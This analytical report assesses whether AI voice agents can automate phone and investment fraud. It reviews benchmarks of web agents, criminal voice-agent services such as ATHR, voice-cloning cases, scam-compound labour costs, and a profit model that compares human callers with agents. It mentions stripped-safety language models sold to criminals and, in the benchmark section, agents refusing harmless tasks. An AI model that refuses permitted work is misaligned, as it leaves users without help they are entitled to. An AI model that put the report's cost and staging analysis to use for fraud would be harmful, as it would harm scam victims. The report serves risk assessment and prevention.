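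Agents did much worse on live websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The test software blocked the last request in each task, so no order or application went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, and 68 of the tasks were not completed by any model.

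Sites' anti-bot checks often blocked the agents. Some agents refused harmless tasks, and many filled in the whole form but stopped before pressing the final button. These refusals and early stops may reflect developers' caution more than the models' abilities. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) makes the related point that failures in any test on live sites combine what the agent couldn't do with what the site didn't allow. An estimate of fraud needs to include both, since a criminal's agent would also face the site's defences.

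*ClawBench* is less informative about banks than its realism suggests, because Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that required a phone code or identity check, as well as real payments they couldn't safely intercept. A transfer from someone else's account may involve all of these, although in a scam the victim supplies the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 each completed half of the finance tasks, but the percentages imply there were only about six.

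Newer models score higher on another benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which sets long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. But these scores include partial credit and come from a subset of tasks that need no internet connection. A partly completed bank transfer yields no money, so the share of tasks completed in full is the better guide. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists a run in which Claude Opus 5 earned 68.3% with partial credit but finished only 31.4% of the tasks. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), which counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%.

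Those strict scores probably understate how well the same models would handle a bank transfer, which took 26 actions in 2024, whereas the run with Claude Opus 5 allowed up to 500 steps per task. In one example from *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 was trying to book a hotel room on a page with a moving pop-up and buttons that didn't respond. It eventually reached the checkout page by working out its address. Faulty pages are less likely to stop such an agent than they were in 2024, but GPT-5.5 needed more than 130 steps, and few victims would wait on the phone that long.

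### Which stages researchers have tested

No published study appears to test a whole theft, from persuading an unprepared target to taking the money and cashing out. Researchers could hardly run one, since it would mean stealing from people who hadn't agreed to take part. They have tested the stages separately, though for cash-out the lawful benchmarks cover only the skills it requires.

| Study | Obtaining targets | Reaching them | Persuading them | Carrying out the theft | Cash-out |
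|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | No | No | No, the victim believed everything | Yes, on real websites | No |
| Badhe | No | No | Only scripted programs, in text | No | No |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | No, an operator supplied the details | Yes, but people expected the calls | Yes, paid role-players | No, it stopped once it had the secret | No |
| Heiding and colleagues, on voice | No | No, recordings | Yes, but only stated intentions | No | No |
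| Heiding and colleagues, on email | Partly, AI researched volunteers | Yes, by email | Yes, as far as a click | No | No |
| Tu and colleagues | No | Yes, without warning | Yes, with a recording and no AI | No | No |
| Ray and colleagues | No | No | No | Lawful service tasks only | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | No | Lawful tasks on live websites only | No |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | No | No | No | Lawful computer tasks only | No |

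Nobody has tested whether agents can cash out stolen money. The cryptocurrency transfer in the 2024 experiment came closest, because a criminal can receive cryptocurrency without using someone else's bank account, but the test ended once the transfer went through.

Multiplying rates from different rows would give an unreliable estimate of how often a whole scam succeeds, because the studies used different people and tasks, and the stages of a real call affect each other. While the agent struggles with a web page, the victim has time to grow suspicious. If the agent mishears the password, it has to ask again, which gives the victim another chance to realize that a real bank employee would not need it.

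But a criminal group doesn't need to automate every step. If an agent obtains a password and then gets stuck on the bank's website, it can pass the details to a person. The agents' poor performance on live websites is therefore a much bigger problem for full automation than for an operation that uses agents for the calls and a few people to move the money.

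## What criminals have been seen doing with voice agents

Criminals can already buy a service called ATHR, in which an AI agent does the talking while one person runs the rest of the scam from a web browser. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes the service, which sells on criminal networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. Its sale is good evidence that criminals are selling voice agents to each other, but much weaker evidence that the agents have stolen from anyone.

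### ATHR

With ATHR, the victim makes the call. She gets an email that looks like a security alert from a company such as Google or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The email contains a phone number but no suspicious link, so email filters have little to detect. When she calls, ATHR connects her to either a human operator or an AI agent. The agent follows a ten-part script about an invented security problem and ends by asking for a six-digit verification code. ATHR also supplies fake login pages for eight brands. The operator can watch what the victim types and change the page she sees during the call.

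This design avoids two of the problems that voice agents had in experiments. Most of Tu and colleagues' calls reached voicemail, but someone who rings ATHR's number is already worried and ready to talk. The scam still loses most of its targets, many of whom will have ignored the email, but the agent spends no time on them. Mishearing also matters less, since the agent needs only six digits from the caller.

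Abnormal AI, which sells email security, published screenshots of the platform. One shows a dashboard with 243 total interactions and 12 active sessions. Others show part of the agent's script, a list of captured logins with the times people entered them, and the screen human operators use.

The 243 interactions could be phone calls, visits to the fake login pages or something else, and Abnormal AI doesn't separate those handled by the AI from those handled by people. It also doesn't report the number of victims, the success rate or the amount of money stolen. Even if every interaction was a call that the AI answered, ten people could have done the same work by answering about 25 calls each. The seller also has an incentive to show potential customers a busy dashboard.

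The price is slightly better evidence, since asking for 10% of profits suggests that buyers can make some. But the seller also collects $4,000 upfront, so they earn money even if the agent never fools anyone, and people who sell tools to criminals sometimes cheat their customers.

Abnormal AI concludes that ATHR automates the whole interaction and no longer needs trained callers. That may be true of the phone call, but the tools Abnormal AI describes go no further than stealing the login. Someone still has to get into the account, take the money and cash out, so ATHR belongs in the middle degree of automation. The seller also built a full workspace for human operators, with a call queue and an AI assistant, presumably because it expects some customers to prefer human callers.

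### ShinyHunters and the commercial platforms

ShinyHunters steals data from companies and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Büyükkaya (2025), in *ShinyHunters Calling*, written for the security company EclecticIQ, reported that the group's affiliates had automated deceptive calls at scale using Bland and Vapi, commercial platforms on which ordinary businesses build voice agents. According to Büyükkaya, the agents changed their story in response to the victim's reactions.

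The published evidence for this is thin. The report illustrates the claim with a diagram of how such a campaign works and two screenshots of Bland, one showing its feature for planning conversations and the other its choice of voices. Anyone with a Bland account could have taken the screenshots. Büyükkaya provides no recording or transcript of an AI call and doesn't identify anyone who received one. By contrast, the report includes a video of a robocall that asks the victim to press 1. EclecticIQ may have better evidence of the AI calls but have chosen not to publish it.

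The same report also contains evidence that ShinyHunters relied on human callers. The group's leader, who uses the name ShinyCorp, said in a Telegram message that members of Scattered Spider carried out all the voice phishing. Scattered Spider is a loose network of hackers known for talking their way past company help desks. ShinyCorp was also recruiting callers on Telegram and choosing people who had already shown they could deceive someone over the phone. A group with effective AI agents would have less need to recruit skilled callers.

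ShinyCorp's statement doesn't rule out voice agents, though, because it concerns who ran the calls, and a Scattered Spider member could have run them through Bland. ShinyCorp also leads an extortion group and is not a reliable witness. Both accounts could be true if hired callers made the important calls and a few affiliates experimented with agents.

In the one set of calls that the report describes in detail, attackers posing as IT staff talked employees into connecting a malicious application to Salesforce, which companies use to store customer records. The attackers then copied the data and demanded payments of $1 million or more. Büyükkaya doesn't attribute any of these thefts specifically to an AI agent. Human callers were still doing this kind of work in 2026 on the criminal platform that Okta examined. A platform like that would probably have switched to agents if they had clearly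 outperformed people in 2025.

### Human criminals with artificial voices

People appear to have done the talking in the largest recent thefts involving AI voices. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that US prosecutors have charged three men over a scheme that took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. Prosecutors say the men used AI to look or sound like the chief executive when they contacted employees, and asked for help with a confidential deal. They then sent the employees to speak to the company's supposed lawyers, whom they also impersonated with AI. One man usually played the lawyers, working from a script, and another laundered the money. None of the three has stood trial, and the United States is still seeking their extradition.

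Greig lists losses for six victims, including two hospitals and a pet food company. They total about $32 million, an average of more than $5 million each. With sums that large, criminals gain almost nothing by saving on a caller's wages. They would rather have a skilled person spend a week on one victim, and they used AI to disguise that person.

Reports of two cases from September 2026 establish that criminals used voice cloning, but not that they used a voice agent. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp identity helped criminals obtain $108 million in transfers from Fideuram, an Italian private bank, and that about €36 million is still missing. Enikos' *Το ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026) reports that Greek police arrested two members of a group that had cloned the voices of victims'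 relatives and taken more than €1 million. Police describe the group as a structured organisation with assigned roles.

Some large frauds still depend on people who build a relationship with the victim. In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) announced ten arrests in an investment fraud that Austrian and Albanian investigators had pursued for more than two years. "Retention agents" posed as brokers and handled each victim after the first contact, much as closers do.

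### Software for scam workers

Eric Huber, who leads work on criminal adversaries at TD Bank, has given the best public account of the AI tools that scam compounds use. He demonstrated several in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes translation software, programs that suggest replies, and a customer database that tracks each victim and sets workers' daily contact targets. One app, Editone, uses a profile of the victim and an invented persona to write more convincing replies, and can also clone voices.

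According to Witts, Huber stressed that these tools do not automate the attacks. In Huber's words, they "help some poor person do the scamming". This is direct evidence that AI has not yet replaced the workers in the operations he studied. It applies less well to phone fraud by small crews. The tools he showed mainly support long online relationships that end in a fake investment. Compounds also already have a captive workforce, so a criminal with $4,000 and no staff has a stronger reason to try an agent.

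Huber generally takes the threat from AI seriously. In March he told another security conference that it was "not hype", according to American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026). He also demonstrated ProKYC, a tool that automates part of a fraud, as Seals reports in *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (2026). ProKYC forges identity documents and makes fake video to pass the checks for opening an account, and newer versions respond automatically to the checking system's requests. Criminals could use an account opened this way to receive stolen money instead of borrowing a student's, so AI may be helping with cash-out sooner than its record on bank websites suggests.

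### Police warnings about AI agents

Police organisations have described AI agents in much stronger terms than the individual cases support. The Irish Examiner's *Interpol* summarises a report in which the international police organisation says agents can conduct "the entire fraud process". The steps it lists are researching victims, collecting their credentials, breaking into computer systems, choosing valuable data and writing ransom demands. These make up an extortion attack on a computer network rather than a phone scam, and an agent could carry out all of them without speaking to anyone.

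Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) warns that AI increasingly lets criminals commit crimes "without direct involvement in the operations". The warning covers cybercrime as a whole, including malicious software and phishing emails. It supports the view that criminals want more automation, but it isn't evidence that a voice agent has completed a theft.

Europol also documents equipment that an automated calling operation could use. According to a summary of its findings by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, SIM boxes hold hundreds of SIM cards and let criminals make cheap calls while hiding where the calls come from. Gangs often run these boxes remotely from another country. Criminals can also buy language models with their safety restrictions removed, so someone setting up a voice agent would not have to build everything themselves.

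### Grading the cases

In the table, "strong" means investigators or researchers have shown directly who or what did the work, and "weak" means the central claim depends on an assertion or a seller's own material.

| Case | Who did the talking | Degree of automation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATHR | AI agent or human operator | Middle: AI holds the call, a human finishes | Moderate that the product works as described, weak that it has robbed people |
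| ShinyHunters | Disputed: AI agents or hired callers | Middle at most | Weak for AI agents |
| $129 million company fraud | People using AI voices and images | Lowest: AI helps a human caller | Fairly strong, but no trial yet |
| Fideuram | Probably a person using a cloned voice | Probably lowest | Moderate for cloning, weak on who controlled the voice |
| Greek relatives fraud | Probably people using cloned voices | Probably lowest | Moderate for cloning, weak on who controlled the voices |
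| Tools that Huber demonstrated | Scam workers, mostly in writing | Lowest | Strong for what the tools do |

None of these cases was fully automated, and the evidence is strongest for those in which people did most of the work. This is partly because prosecutors need someone to charge, and a large group of callers leaves more suspects, witnesses and messages than one person running voice agents.

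Court cases also lag behind the technology. The $129 million scheme began in 2024, and the investigation in Austria and Albania took more than two years. Voice agents have improved greatly in that time, so arrests in 2026 are a better guide to what criminals were doing one or two years earlier than to what they can do now. A criminal who tried voice agents in 2024 and gave up might get a very different result today.

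### The FBI's count of AI-related fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, with losses of $893,346,472. These complaints made up 2.2% of all those the agency's internet crime centre received in 2025, and accounted for 4.3% of the losses. The FBI did not use this category in 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't show whether AI-related crime is growing.

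Most of the money has little to do with impersonation by phone.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar frauds | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
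| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes AI-written conversations and fake videos of celebrities in these cases. Technical support and government impersonation scams are more like the calls a voice agent would make, but AI-related complaints account for under 1% of the losses in each. Losses to "distress" scams, in which criminals may clone a relative's voice, came to a little over $5 million.

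These figures could understate or overstate AI use. Victims often can't tell that AI was involved, as the FBI notes about investment fraud. But a complaint about a worthless "AI trading" scheme might count as AI-related even if only people ran it. The FBI's breakdown assigns a type of crime to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so the smaller categories are incomplete. No category separates voice agents from cloned voices, fake videos or AI-written messages.

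The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. This is partly because investment frauds, which are unusually costly with or without AI, make up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the average AI-related loss was about $145,000, roughly 22% more than the overall average of $118,500. People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all losses.

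### Why operations that buy AI tools earn more

*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) reports a larger gap. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, presented the testimony to a US Senate committee in January. Scam operations with visible payments to sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518, and they received about nine times as many transfers per day.

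Burns Koven takes this as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. That could be partly right, but operations that were already large would also buy more tools. Suppose AI tools had no effect, and that 20 large operations earned $4 million each while 80 small ones earned $400,000 each. If 15 of the large operations and four of the small ones bought AI tools, the buyers would average about $3.2 million and the others about $620,000. That gap would be slightly wider than the one Chainalysis found.

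Chainalysis's other figures suggest that an operation's size explains a lot. Operations that bought phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. The buyers were probably big professional operations, since a set of fake web pages is unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 688. Large operations also make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to find a link to an AI seller.

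The comparison group is unreliable too. Many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment methods that Chainalysis can't see, so some of the operations it counts as having no link to AI sellers probably use AI every day. Comparing the same operations before and after they bought a tool would give a better estimate of its effect, although an operation might hire more people at the same time.

We could learn little about voice agents even from a sound estimate, because the AI sellers that Burns Koven describes mostly offer face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. These tools help human scammers on video calls and in text chats.

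People have nevertheless begun to cite the 4.5-fold difference as a general fact about AI and fraud. Seals reports that Interpol concluded in March 2026 that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Interpol may have reached that number independently, but it matches the ratio Chainalysis gave the Senate two months earlier. If Interpol took it from there, "profitable" is the wrong word, because Chainalysis measured revenue, before the operations paid their workers and money launderers.

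## What scam operations pay for human labour

Most of the people who talk to scam victims earn little. Captive workers in one Myanmar compound earned about $3 an hour in 2022, and first callers in a Georgian call centre earned roughly $8 to $10 an hour in 2023. The closers who extract the large sums can earn more than ten times as much. An operation that replaced only its lowest-paid talkers with voice agents would therefore cut its labour costs by a smaller share than its jobs.

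Operations get this labour in three main ways. Compounds hold workers captive, call centres pay staff salaries and bonuses, and smaller crews pay freelancers by the call or promise them a share of the stolen money.

### Scam compounds

A scam compound is a guarded site where workers, many of them trafficked, run scams under quotas. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. Recruiters deceived most of them about the work or the conditions, and the office regards people who were tricked or forced into the work as victims of trafficking. Survivors told its researchers that they had worked 16 to 19 hours a day, sometimes for months without a day off. A man from Sri Lanka said managers put workers in containers of water for hours if they missed their monthly targets.

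Most of the survivors received some pay, but none received the full salary recruiters had promised. Managers deducted money for minor infractions and recorded missed quotas as debts. Some managers demanded payment of a "bill" for recruitment and living costs before letting people go. The bill was over $3,000 in one case and $4,500 in another. Families have faced ransom demands as high as $100,000.

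In 2022, Yihao Lu, who also uses the name Neo Lu, accepted a translator's job in Thailand, but traffickers took him across the border to a compound in Myanmar, where he spent seven months. He worked as a bookkeeper and refused to defraud anyone. In Little Red Podcast's *The Pig Butcher's Payroll*, he says he worked 100 hours a week, with one day off a month, for 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), apparently per month, or about $3.20 an hour. The people who wrote to victims may have earned a different amount.

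The managers wanted $70,000 to release him, more than four years' pay. Compounds can collect ransoms for captive workers as well as profit from their labour, so a compound that replaced them with software would lose the ransoms. The workers might be sold rather than freed, since OHCHR reports that compounds buy and sell workers.

Lu's account also suggests that money laundering cost his syndicate more than wages did. His records show that the syndicate took $4.4 million from 214 victims in five months, an average of about $20,600 each. Lu says money launderers usually kept about 20%, which would be $880,000. He remembers about 70 people in one workroom. If all of them earned what he did, their wages for the five months would have come to about $490,000.

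Gressel and colleagues, who ran the seven-day WhatsApp trial, also interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 had more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using survivors' sketches of the floor plan and staffing data that its personnel office confirmed. About 260 people, or 87% of the staff, did scripted conversation, finding victims and spending weeks winning their trust. The other 13%, about 40 people, did the closing, management, money laundering and technical work. Other compounds may divide the work differently, and the figures don't show how many of the 40 were closers.

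From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using it every day. Workers pasted a victim's messages into ChatGPT and asked it for a reply, or used it to translate and polish their own drafts. Managers who feared government surveillance told them to avoid Chinese models. Nobody described an AI system that ran a whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI models.

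That is useful evidence about motive but weak evidence about phone calls, because the work in these compounds is mostly text and one worker may keep dozens of conversations going at once. At $3.20 an hour, someone handling 20 chats costs 16 cents per chat. On the phone, the whole hourly wage goes on one victim. The insiders' comparison is also one to two years old, and they gave no prices. A compound that already houses and guards 300 people can make them work another hour for almost nothing, so its managers may have found AI expensive when a new operation would not.

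### Salaried call centres

The best records of what salaried scam workers bring in come from Scam Empire, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, Swedish Television and about 30 other media partners. An anonymous source leaked 1.9 terabytes of files from two groups of call centres that sold fake investments by phone. One, A.K. Group, worked from Tbilisi, Georgia, and the other had offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus. The *Scam Empire FAQ* by Qurium, a non-profit that took part in the investigation, gives the staff numbers, takings and number of victims for each group. The last four rows of the table follow from those figures.

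| | A.K. Group | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2022 to February 2025 (34 months) | January 2021 to December 2024 (48 months) |
| Staff | About 85 in April 2024 | At least 480 in August 2023 |
| Takings | $35.3 million | $247 million |
| Paying victims | Over 6,000 | Nearly 27,000 |
| Takings per victim | About $5,900 | About $9,100 |
| Takings per worker, whole period | About $415,000 | About $515,000 |
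| Takings per worker, per year | About $147,000 | About $129,000 |
| Victims per worker, per year | About 25 | About 14 |

The second network took more per worker in total but less per year, because its records cover a longer period. The annual figures are rough, since each uses a headcount from a single month. If A.K. Group had fewer staff in 2022 than in 2024, its average worker brought in more than $147,000 a year. The Georgian headcount also includes back-office employees, so the amount taken per person on the phone must have been higher.

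UN figures for the compounds give a similar result. OHCHR cites an estimate that the industry in the Mekong region is worth over $43.8 billion a year, which is $146,000 per worker if divided by 300,000 workers. The close match with A.K. Group is partly luck, because some of those workers are outside the Mekong region. Estimates of the industry's size are also uncertain. OHCHR's report describes the worldwide total of about $64 billion as "profits", while the summary by UN News (2026) describes it as "revenues". But one Bangladeshi survivor had to sign a contract requiring a similar amount, $200,000 in profit over 18 months, or about $133,000 a year.

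The call centres' profit per worker was lower than their takings per worker, because they had to pay their staff, the marketers who supplied victims' details, the phone companies and the launderers. Qurium's *The Milking* overlooks these costs. It describes 98% of the deposits as "pure profit" because victims managed to withdraw only 2%.

The best source on pay is *Scammers' Paradise?* (2026), a study of scam call centres in eight former Soviet countries by GI-TOC, a research organisation in Geneva. First callers at one Georgian call centre reported earning the equivalent of $1,400 to $1,800 a month in 2023, when the average salary in Georgia was $580. Managers earned $3,600. An operation could therefore pay first callers two or three times the local average and still spend only about an eighth of the $12,200 that A.K. Group took in per worker per month.

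Much of this pay depends on results. Envirotech, another scam operation with a call centre in Tbilisi, advertised for a German speaker at 1,500 lari a month (about $540) and said bonuses would raise average pay to between 3,000 and 5,000 lari. An employee who persuaded nobody would cost about $3 an hour, roughly the same as Lu. The operation pays bonuses only when money comes in, but it would have to pay for a voice agent's calls even if they fooled nobody.

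Pay was lower elsewhere in the region. A former employee of a Moscow call centre said monthly salaries ranged from $950 to $2,100 and bonuses could double them. In a bad month, many staff would have earned less than the city's 2025 average of $2,000. In Ukraine, recruits often leave when they discover that the basic wage is low and bonuses are hard to get, and managers threaten successful scammers to stop them leaving. But staff in Georgia can usually change employers freely, and one woman moved only after a rival had outbid her employer several times.

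The leak gives only a rough idea of call volumes. Qurium reports that the call centres make millions of calls a year through five internet phone providers. One million calls a year across the two networks would be about 1,770 per employee, or seven per working day. The staff who made calls must have averaged more than that, because the headcounts include back-office staff and the total was more than one million.

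### From first caller to closer

Investment call centres pay some staff far more than others because they divide each scam between people with different skills. Affiliate marketers place advertisements online and pass on the details of anyone who registers. A first caller, whom the industry calls a "conversion agent", rings within a day, often within minutes. The agent follows a script, asks about age, job, salary and savings goals, and helps the victim upload identity documents. The agent's goal is a first deposit of about $250. According to Qurium, one in 14 people who register makes that deposit.

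At that rate, A.K. Group would have needed about 84,000 registrations to get its 6,000 paying victims, so its first callers must have spent much of their time on people who never paid. A cheap voice agent would suit this work if it converted about as many people as a human caller.

The victim's new "trading expert", or retention agent, usually calls the next day. Retention agents close the sale, but their work often lasts six months or more. They remember victims' hobbies and family troubles, guide them around a fake trading platform, and watch their screens through remote-access software. They turn every excuse for why a victim can't withdraw money into a reason to send more. *The Return of the Scammers*, by the Georgian investigative outlet iFact, found that the retention team generated the most revenue for A.K. Group.

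GI-TOC reports that high-performing closers in Georgia can earn up to $20,000 a month and an experienced team leader as much as $30,000. Two retention employees said their largest single payments had been about $30,000 and $37,000. Managers also rewarded successful agents with cars, luxury watches and trips. These figures are for top earners in their best months, so the average closer probably earns much less.

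Senior staff can pass on some closing skills during live calls. An employee known as a "whisperer" listens to a new retention agent's calls, watches the screen, and dictates lines that the agent repeats word for word. If a victim becomes angry or refuses to continue, the call centre may switch to a more senior agent or someone from the supposed "finance department". In one case, a team leader suggested that a Canadian victim might open up to a woman. Several people often share the closer's role, so an operation could use AI for one part of it without giving it the whole relationship.

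Impersonation scams can also involve several callers. In a version common in Kyrgyzstan, one caller pretends to be an intelligence officer and frightens the victim with invented charges. Another, supposedly from the national bank, offers to protect the victim's savings. Sometimes a third claims to be settling the matter. One woman sold her apartment and transferred $76,000. A voice agent could play all these parts in different voices, so the operation would no longer need two or three people per victim.

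### Freelance callers

Freelancers who call company help desks can earn much more. In February 2026, an alliance of the hacking groups Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters posted an offer on Telegram to pay women $500 to $1,000 upfront for each call to an IT help desk, with the script supplied. Miller-Osborn (2026) describes the offer in *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women*, written for the security company Dataminr. Miller-Osborn suspects that the alliance wants women because help-desk staff may have learned to expect a different kind of caller.

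The post is only an offer, so it doesn't prove that anyone was paid. But it is another reason to doubt that ShinyHunters affiliates had successfully automated their calls in 2025, since a group with good voice agents could have used female voices instead of offering women $500 to read a script.

A fee of $1,000 per call is small compared with the $1 million or more that attackers demanded after the Salesforce calls. If one call in 20 led to a $1 million payment, callers' fees would take 2% of the proceeds. The attackers would gain far more by doubling the callers' success rate than by eliminating their fees.

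Other crews pay a share of the money, as the Ukrainian network that Eurojust described did. Supporting jobs can be paid the same way. GI-TOC describes a man who travelled 4,000 kilometres from Novosibirsk to St Petersburg to collect the equivalent of $30,000 in cash from a victim. The scammers paid for his travel and hotel and promised him 2%, or about $600. Lu's launderers took 20%, and the seller of ATHR, the criminal voice agent service, asks for 10% of its customers' profits. These rates come from different operations, so they don't show how a typical crew divides its proceeds, but they suggest that a crew can pay more to have money laundered than to have it collected in person. Neither job involves persuading the victim.

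### The cost of an hour

Most of the sources report monthly pay but not hours worked. The hourly rates in the table are based on an assumed 40-hour week (173 hours a month) for salaried staff and, for Lu, on his own figure of 100 hours a week (433 a month). The freelancers' rates are based on the assumption that each call takes a full eight-hour day including preparation, so their real hourly rate could be much higher.

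| Worker | Reported pay | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Captive bookkeeper, Myanmar, 2022 | About $1,400 a month | About $3 |
| First caller, Georgia, 2023 | $1,400 to $1,800 a month | $8 to $10 |
| Caller, Moscow, salary only | $950 to $2,100 a month | $5 to $12 |
| Caller, Moscow, with equal bonuses | $1,900 to $4,200 a month | $11 to $24 |
| Manager, Georgia, 2023 | $3,600 a month | About $21 |
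| High performer, Georgia | Up to $20,000 a month | Up to $116 |
| Team leader, Georgia | Up to $30,000 a month | Up to $173 |
| Freelance help-desk caller, 2026 offer | $500 to $1,000 a call | $63 to $125 |

These costs are per paid hour. If first callers in Georgia spend half their shift dialling, waiting and typing notes, each hour of conversation costs $16 to $21. That figure is fairer to compare with a voice agent, which costs money mainly during calls.

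Workers also cost more than their pay. Spread over a year of 100-hour weeks, the "bills" of $3,000 to $4,500 for recruitment and living costs would add 58 to 87 cents an hour, though managers probably inflated them to extort workers. Salaried centres don't have to house their staff but must train them, and the second network sent trainers from Israel to its European offices. Applicants also have to take a polygraph test because the operations worry about hiring informers, which is reasonable given that an anonymous source exposed both networks.

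The cost of guards and bribes is harder to estimate. OHCHR describes compounds with high walls, armed guards and managers who pay police officers. Interviewees told GI-TOC that every call centre in Georgia has a *krysha* ("roof"), meaning official protection. In Ukraine, corrupt officials mostly take regular bribes to leave the call centres alone. A Georgian cybercrime expert said more scammers were moving to Armenia, and GI-TOC suggests this may be because of the price of official protection in Georgia.

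Each extra $100 a month per worker adds about 23 cents an hour in a compound and 58 cents in an ordinary call centre. If guards, housing and bribes cost a compound as much as wages did, an hour of Lu's time would have cost it about $6.50. A gang using voice agents could avoid most of the housing and guards, and perhaps some of the bribes, because an official is less likely to notice a few people with laptops than an office of 85. It would still need protection if investigators traced the money.

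### Which workers an agent could replace

Of the people who work by phone, first callers look easiest to replace. Their calls follow a script, have a clear goal and require more patience than brilliance. Qurium describes these callers as endlessly patient with people who struggle to log in or upload a document. This work resembles customer service, where voice agents have improved quickly. First callers also ask for a fairly small deposit, $250, so if a voice agent ruins a call, the operation loses only the chance of that deposit and whatever might have followed.

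In scam compounds, the closest equivalents are the workers who write to victims, but a text-based language model could replace most of them. Some already do little more than paste messages into such a model. If trafficked workers became unnecessary, their captors would have less reason to recruit more, but the people already in the compounds would still need to be rescued.

Replacing first callers with voice agents would cut the wage bill by a smaller percentage than the headcount. If a call centre employs 40 first callers at $1,600 a month and ten closers who average $8,000, the first callers are 80% of the phone staff but receive only 44% of the pay. Replacing all 40 would therefore save 44% of the wage bill, minus the cost of the agents.

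Closers earn more because a mistake at their stage can waste months of work. A retention agent has to notice hesitation, invent an explanation for a failed withdrawal, and know when to stop pushing. All 145 insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study said that compounds give this stage to senior specialists. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing it even if AI takes over the earlier stages. The insiders' accounts are good evidence of how compounds work now but weaker evidence of what AI can't do, because some of the insiders held senior jobs and few people think their own work is easy to automate.

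Bosses also need to trust their closers. Lu was told that workers who rose to middle management had taken part in too much fraud to turn back, which made them unlikely to go to the police. Using a voice agent would remove the risk of a closer informing on the gang, but the company that runs the agent may keep recordings. A boss who wants to avoid leaving evidence might therefore prefer an open-weight model, which the gang can run on its own computers, even if a commercial agent is better at closing.

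Scam operations also pay more for language skills, though that premium may disappear sooner. Georgian call centres often hire students who speak foreign languages, and Envirotech wanted a German speaker because Germany was so lucrative. A voice agent that speaks good German could take over the first calls, so the gang would need only a few German-speaking closers. If a whisperer who understands the victim's language fed them lines, even the closers might need little more than a convincing accent and the ability to repeat what they hear.

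## The cost of a call and the profit per hour

A scam operation gains by replacing a caller with a voice agent if the agent costs less or persuades more people. A simple formula combines the two:

hourly profit = n(pLk − c) − w

Here n is the number of calls per hour, p is the share of calls that end in a payment, and L is the average payment. The operation keeps a share k of each payment after cash-out. Each call costs c, which covers things like the phone line and the target's details. The caller costs w per hour, which is either a person's pay or the price of running a voice agent.

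This example uses invented round numbers. A caller makes ten calls an hour, and one call in 200 ends in a payment of $1,000. Cashing out takes half of the payment, so the operation keeps $500, or an average of $2.50 per call. After other costs of 10 cents per call, ten calls bring in $24. The hourly profit is then $14 with a human caller who costs $10 an hour, and $20 with an equally persuasive voice agent that costs $4 an hour.

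A small drop in the agent's success rate would erase most of its $6 advantage. If the agent persuaded one person in 250 instead of one in 200, it would bring in $5 less per hour and earn only $1 more than the human.

### What the 2024 systems cost

Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that ViKing, their 2024 test system, cost between $0.50 and $1.16 per success. The average attempt to obtain a secret lasted 109 seconds and cost $0.385. They divided that cost by the success rate, which was 77% among people who had received no warning and 33% among those who had received the strongest one.

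Speech synthesis accounted for 27.7 of the 38.5 cents. The language model cost 6.5 cents, the phone connection 3.2 and speech recognition 1.1. The language model figure is probably too high. In the paper's cost table, the charge for output is always about three times the charge for input, even though the output was far shorter. The researchers seem to have multiplied the price of output by the amount of input. Correcting this would lower the estimate by about 4 cents per call.

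At 38.5 cents for 109 seconds, an hour of conversation cost about $12.70. That was more than the $8 to $10 an hour that first callers in Georgia earned, although they spent part of each hour dialling and waiting.

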